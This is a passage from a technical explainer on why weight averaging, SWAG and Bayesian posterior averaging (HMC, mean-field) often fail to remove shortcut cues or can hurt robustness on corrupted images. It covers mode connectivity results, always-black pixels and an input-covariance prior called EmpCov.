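Group membership predicted these errors much better than sharpness did, which is further evidence that flatness does not generally explain robustness. Networks also tended to stay in their group. In a second task, recognising duplicate questions, networks near the centre of a group moved closer to it, although those near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group late in training. Late checkpoints from a run near the centre would use the same shortcut, and so would their average.

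Averaging two networks from the smaller group did clearly reduce loss on the misleading sentence pairs compared with either original network, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. The intermediate networks probably made many of the same mistakes with less confidence.

This evidence is limited, partly because Juneja and colleagues compared separate fine-tuning runs rather than checkpoints of one run. On the duplicate-question task, the groups' F1 scores for misleading examples differed by only 1.2 points (43.6 and 42.4). Runs of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, formed no clear groups and handled the misleading sentence pairs better.

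### Further training can leave the cue in place

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, planted the misleading feature themselves. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 training images and let its position reveal the label. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without boxes and changed the box and the picture separately. These are the accuracies (%) of networks that had seen boxes on 60% of their original training images:

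| Fine-tuning | No box | Box in a random position | Correct box, random picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 75.8 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Medium learning rate | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

In the last column, an answer is correct if it matches the label indicated by the box, so a high score means the network is ignoring the picture. After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks still followed the box whenever one appeared, but their reasonably good accuracy on clean images did not reveal this.

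In the companion experiments, networks fine-tuned with small or medium learning rates usually remained connected to the original weights by a straight line of low loss, and they kept using the original cue. A large learning rate produced a barrier of high loss on that line and made the networks ignore the box. The third method in the table creates such a barrier deliberately, with a penalty that keeps the loss high between the old and new weights, where weight averaging needs it to be low. A second penalty makes the network's features similar with and without the box.

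These results make it unlikely that averaging late checkpoints would remove such a cue, since late checkpoints usually differ less from each other than a fine-tuned network differs from the original. But checkpoints in the same basin don't necessarily use the same features. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks separated by a loss barrier use different features, but prove it only for a small network on simplified data. The inference about averaging depends on the converse, that networks with no barrier between them use the same features, and Lubana and colleagues list exceptions to that.

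Averaging doesn't solve the sticker swap in the two-weight camera example. The weights (3, 1) rely more on shape and (1, 3) more on the sticker, but both give training apples a score of 4, as does every point on the line between them. After the swap, they give an apple scores of 2 and −2, and their average gives 0, which is a 50% prediction. Averaging could soften the mistake if checkpoints from one run differed in this way, but the experiments suggest that they seldom do.

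### Where faithful Bayesian averaging does harm

Averaging usually fails to help when cues are misleading. On images with noise or other damage, averaging over the posterior can be worse than not averaging. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. Averaging over HMC samples beat the MAP solution by more than 5 points on ordinary test images, but on the most heavily pixelated images, the average scored 44% and the MAP solution 69%.

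They studied smaller networks to find out why. The table shows accuracy (%) for a fully connected network on MNIST digits. Mean-field variational inference is an approximation that takes less compute and fits an independent Gaussian to each weight.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
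| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

Drawing more HMC samples didn't close the gap. On the brightened images, accuracy was 22.3% with 100 samples and 23.4% with 1,200.

HMC still helps under some shifts. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified STL-10 photographs, HMC was more accurate than the MAP solution, though less accurate than a deep ensemble. Its confidence was also better than the MAP solution's by both NLL and ECE, on average over the damaged CIFAR-10 images. But at the highest level of damage, it was worse on both measures for pixelation and for impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels.

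### A pixel that is always black

MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so some pixels near the edge are black, with value zero, in every training example. A unit in the first layer of a fully connected network computes

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose x₁ is one of those black pixels. Then:

1. The product w₁x₁ is zero for every training image, so the likelihood p(D|θ) doesn't depend on w₁.
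2. If the prior treats w₁ as independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior.
3. The MAP solution sets w₁ to the peak of the prior, which is zero for the usual Gaussian.
4. If noise makes x₁ nonzero at test time, the MAP solution still multiplies it by zero. Each posterior sample multiplies it by a random number.

One such pixel does little damage, but many together do more. With 100 of them, a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight (the value Izmailov and colleagues used on MNIST) and noise with a standard deviation of 3, the unwanted input to the unit has a standard deviation of about √100 × 0.1 × 3 = 3 across posterior samples.

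The effects of the random weights don't cancel in a neural network's average prediction, even though the weights are as likely to be negative as positive, because the unit outputs the maximum of its total input and zero. They would cancel in a linear model, where the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. If the other inputs to the unit add up to −1, the MAP solution correctly outputs zero. With the random input added, the average output over posterior samples is about 0.76, so the next layer receives a signal from a unit that should be off.

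### From black pixels to linear dependencies

The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in training. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value. The data then determine w₁ + w₂ but not w₁ − w₂, whose posterior again equals its prior. If w₁ + w₂ is 2, the MAP solution is (1, 1), while posterior samples might include (1.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 1.4). All three output 2 when both pixels are 1. If noise changes the pixels to 1.5 and 0.5, the MAP solution still outputs 2, but the samples output 2.3 and 1.6.

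In general, if every training input satisfies

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_m x_m = c₀

for some fixed numbers c, the posterior of the matching combination of first-layer weights and bias is the prior. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position, so for them the dependency has to hold within each small patch of the image. Units deeper in the network cause a similar problem if they output zero for every training image but not for a damaged one.

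Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise along chosen directions of the MNIST inputs. HMC and the MAP solution were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most. When the noise was along the 50 directions of least variation, HMC lost much of its accuracy and the MAP solution lost hardly any. The explanation also fits which corruptions did the most harm. Noise breaks dependencies between neighbouring pixels, whereas moving a digit sideways leaves its patches the same, and the convolutional HMC network was robust to such movement.

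Very small training sets should cause the same problem because they leave more directions undetermined. With 50 training digits, HMC scored 53.4% and the MAP solution scored 66.4%, but with 1,000 digits both scored about 90%.

### Does SWAG escape?

Izmailov and colleagues argue that SWAG's Gaussian should have little variance in the directions of weights that the training data leave undetermined, because weight decay pulls those weights towards zero and SWAG fits the Gaussian to late checkpoints. They ran no experiment with SWAG, but their argument can be roughly checked against the theory of how late checkpoints are distributed.

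Consider a direction in which the training inputs have variance ε. The curvature of the loss and the variance of its gradient are then both roughly proportional to ε. For simplicity, let both equal ε. Weight decay of strength λ adds λ to the curvature but no noise. With learning rate η, batch size S and N training examples, the earlier formulas become

variance of the checkpoints = ηε / (2S(ε + λ))

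variance of the posterior = 1 / (N(ε + λ))

Here are the standard deviations for η = 0.05, S = 128, N = 50,000 and λ = 0.0005:

| Input variance ε | Checkpoints | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.183 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 |

As the inputs vary less along a direction, the posterior widens until it matches the prior, while the spread of the checkpoints shrinks to zero. For example, if a pixel is always black, the gradient for its weight is zero in every batch, so SGD noise doesn't spread the weight. SWAG is protected under distribution shift because it approximates the posterior poorly in these directions.

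The protection depends on the weights' initial values. When a weight receives no gradient, weight decay multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at each step. At the values above, plain SGD needs about 40,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data, to shrink the weight to 37% of its initial size. The remainder is nearly the same in every checkpoint, so it stays in the SWA mean and in every SWAG draw. The draws would then respond to the noise in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

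Small initial weights limit this damage. When Izmailov and colleagues trained networks without weight decay, those that started with smaller weights were more robust to most kinds of image corruption. A fine-tuned network starts from pretrained weights, and a short run may barely change the weights that the new data don't determine. Those weights may handle the unfamiliar input well if pretraining included similar images, but this experiment doesn't cover fine-tuning.

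The results of Seligmann and colleagues on corrupted CIFAR-10 images are consistent with the argument, since SWAG stayed about as accurate as ordinary (MAP) training and did not collapse as HMC did. But avoiding that collapse only makes SWAG about as robust as MAP training, which lost half its accuracy on the brightened digits.

Closeness to the posterior and robustness can therefore come apart. Mean-field inference shows this too. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix could match the prior in every undetermined direction, so fitting one by variational inference would reproduce HMC's problem. Independent Gaussians can't match it in most such directions, and the mean-field network was more accurate than HMC on all six kinds of damage, if only barely on two. (The always-black pixel is an exception, because it leaves a single weight undetermined, and an independent Gaussian can match that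 weight's prior exactly.)

### Changing the prior

If the trouble comes from random weights in undetermined directions, a prior with little variance there should reduce it. Izmailov and colleagues propose one for the first layer, called EmpCov:

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Σ is now the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, and ε is now a small positive constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance of the weights is only ε. The method uses the training images but not their labels. For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of the image patches.

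For a convolutional HMC network on MNIST, the EmpCov prior raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. It did little for brightness or fog, which raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of the filter's weights, and EmpCov doesn't keep that sum near zero. A second prior that does keep it near zero greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog, but didn't help with Gaussian noise.

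EmpCov also failed to help on Shift-MNIST. Accuracy stayed at about 64% for the convolutional network and fell from 90.8% to 87.0% for the fully connected one. The ten pixels that revealed the label varied strongly in the training images, so the prior allowed large weights on them.
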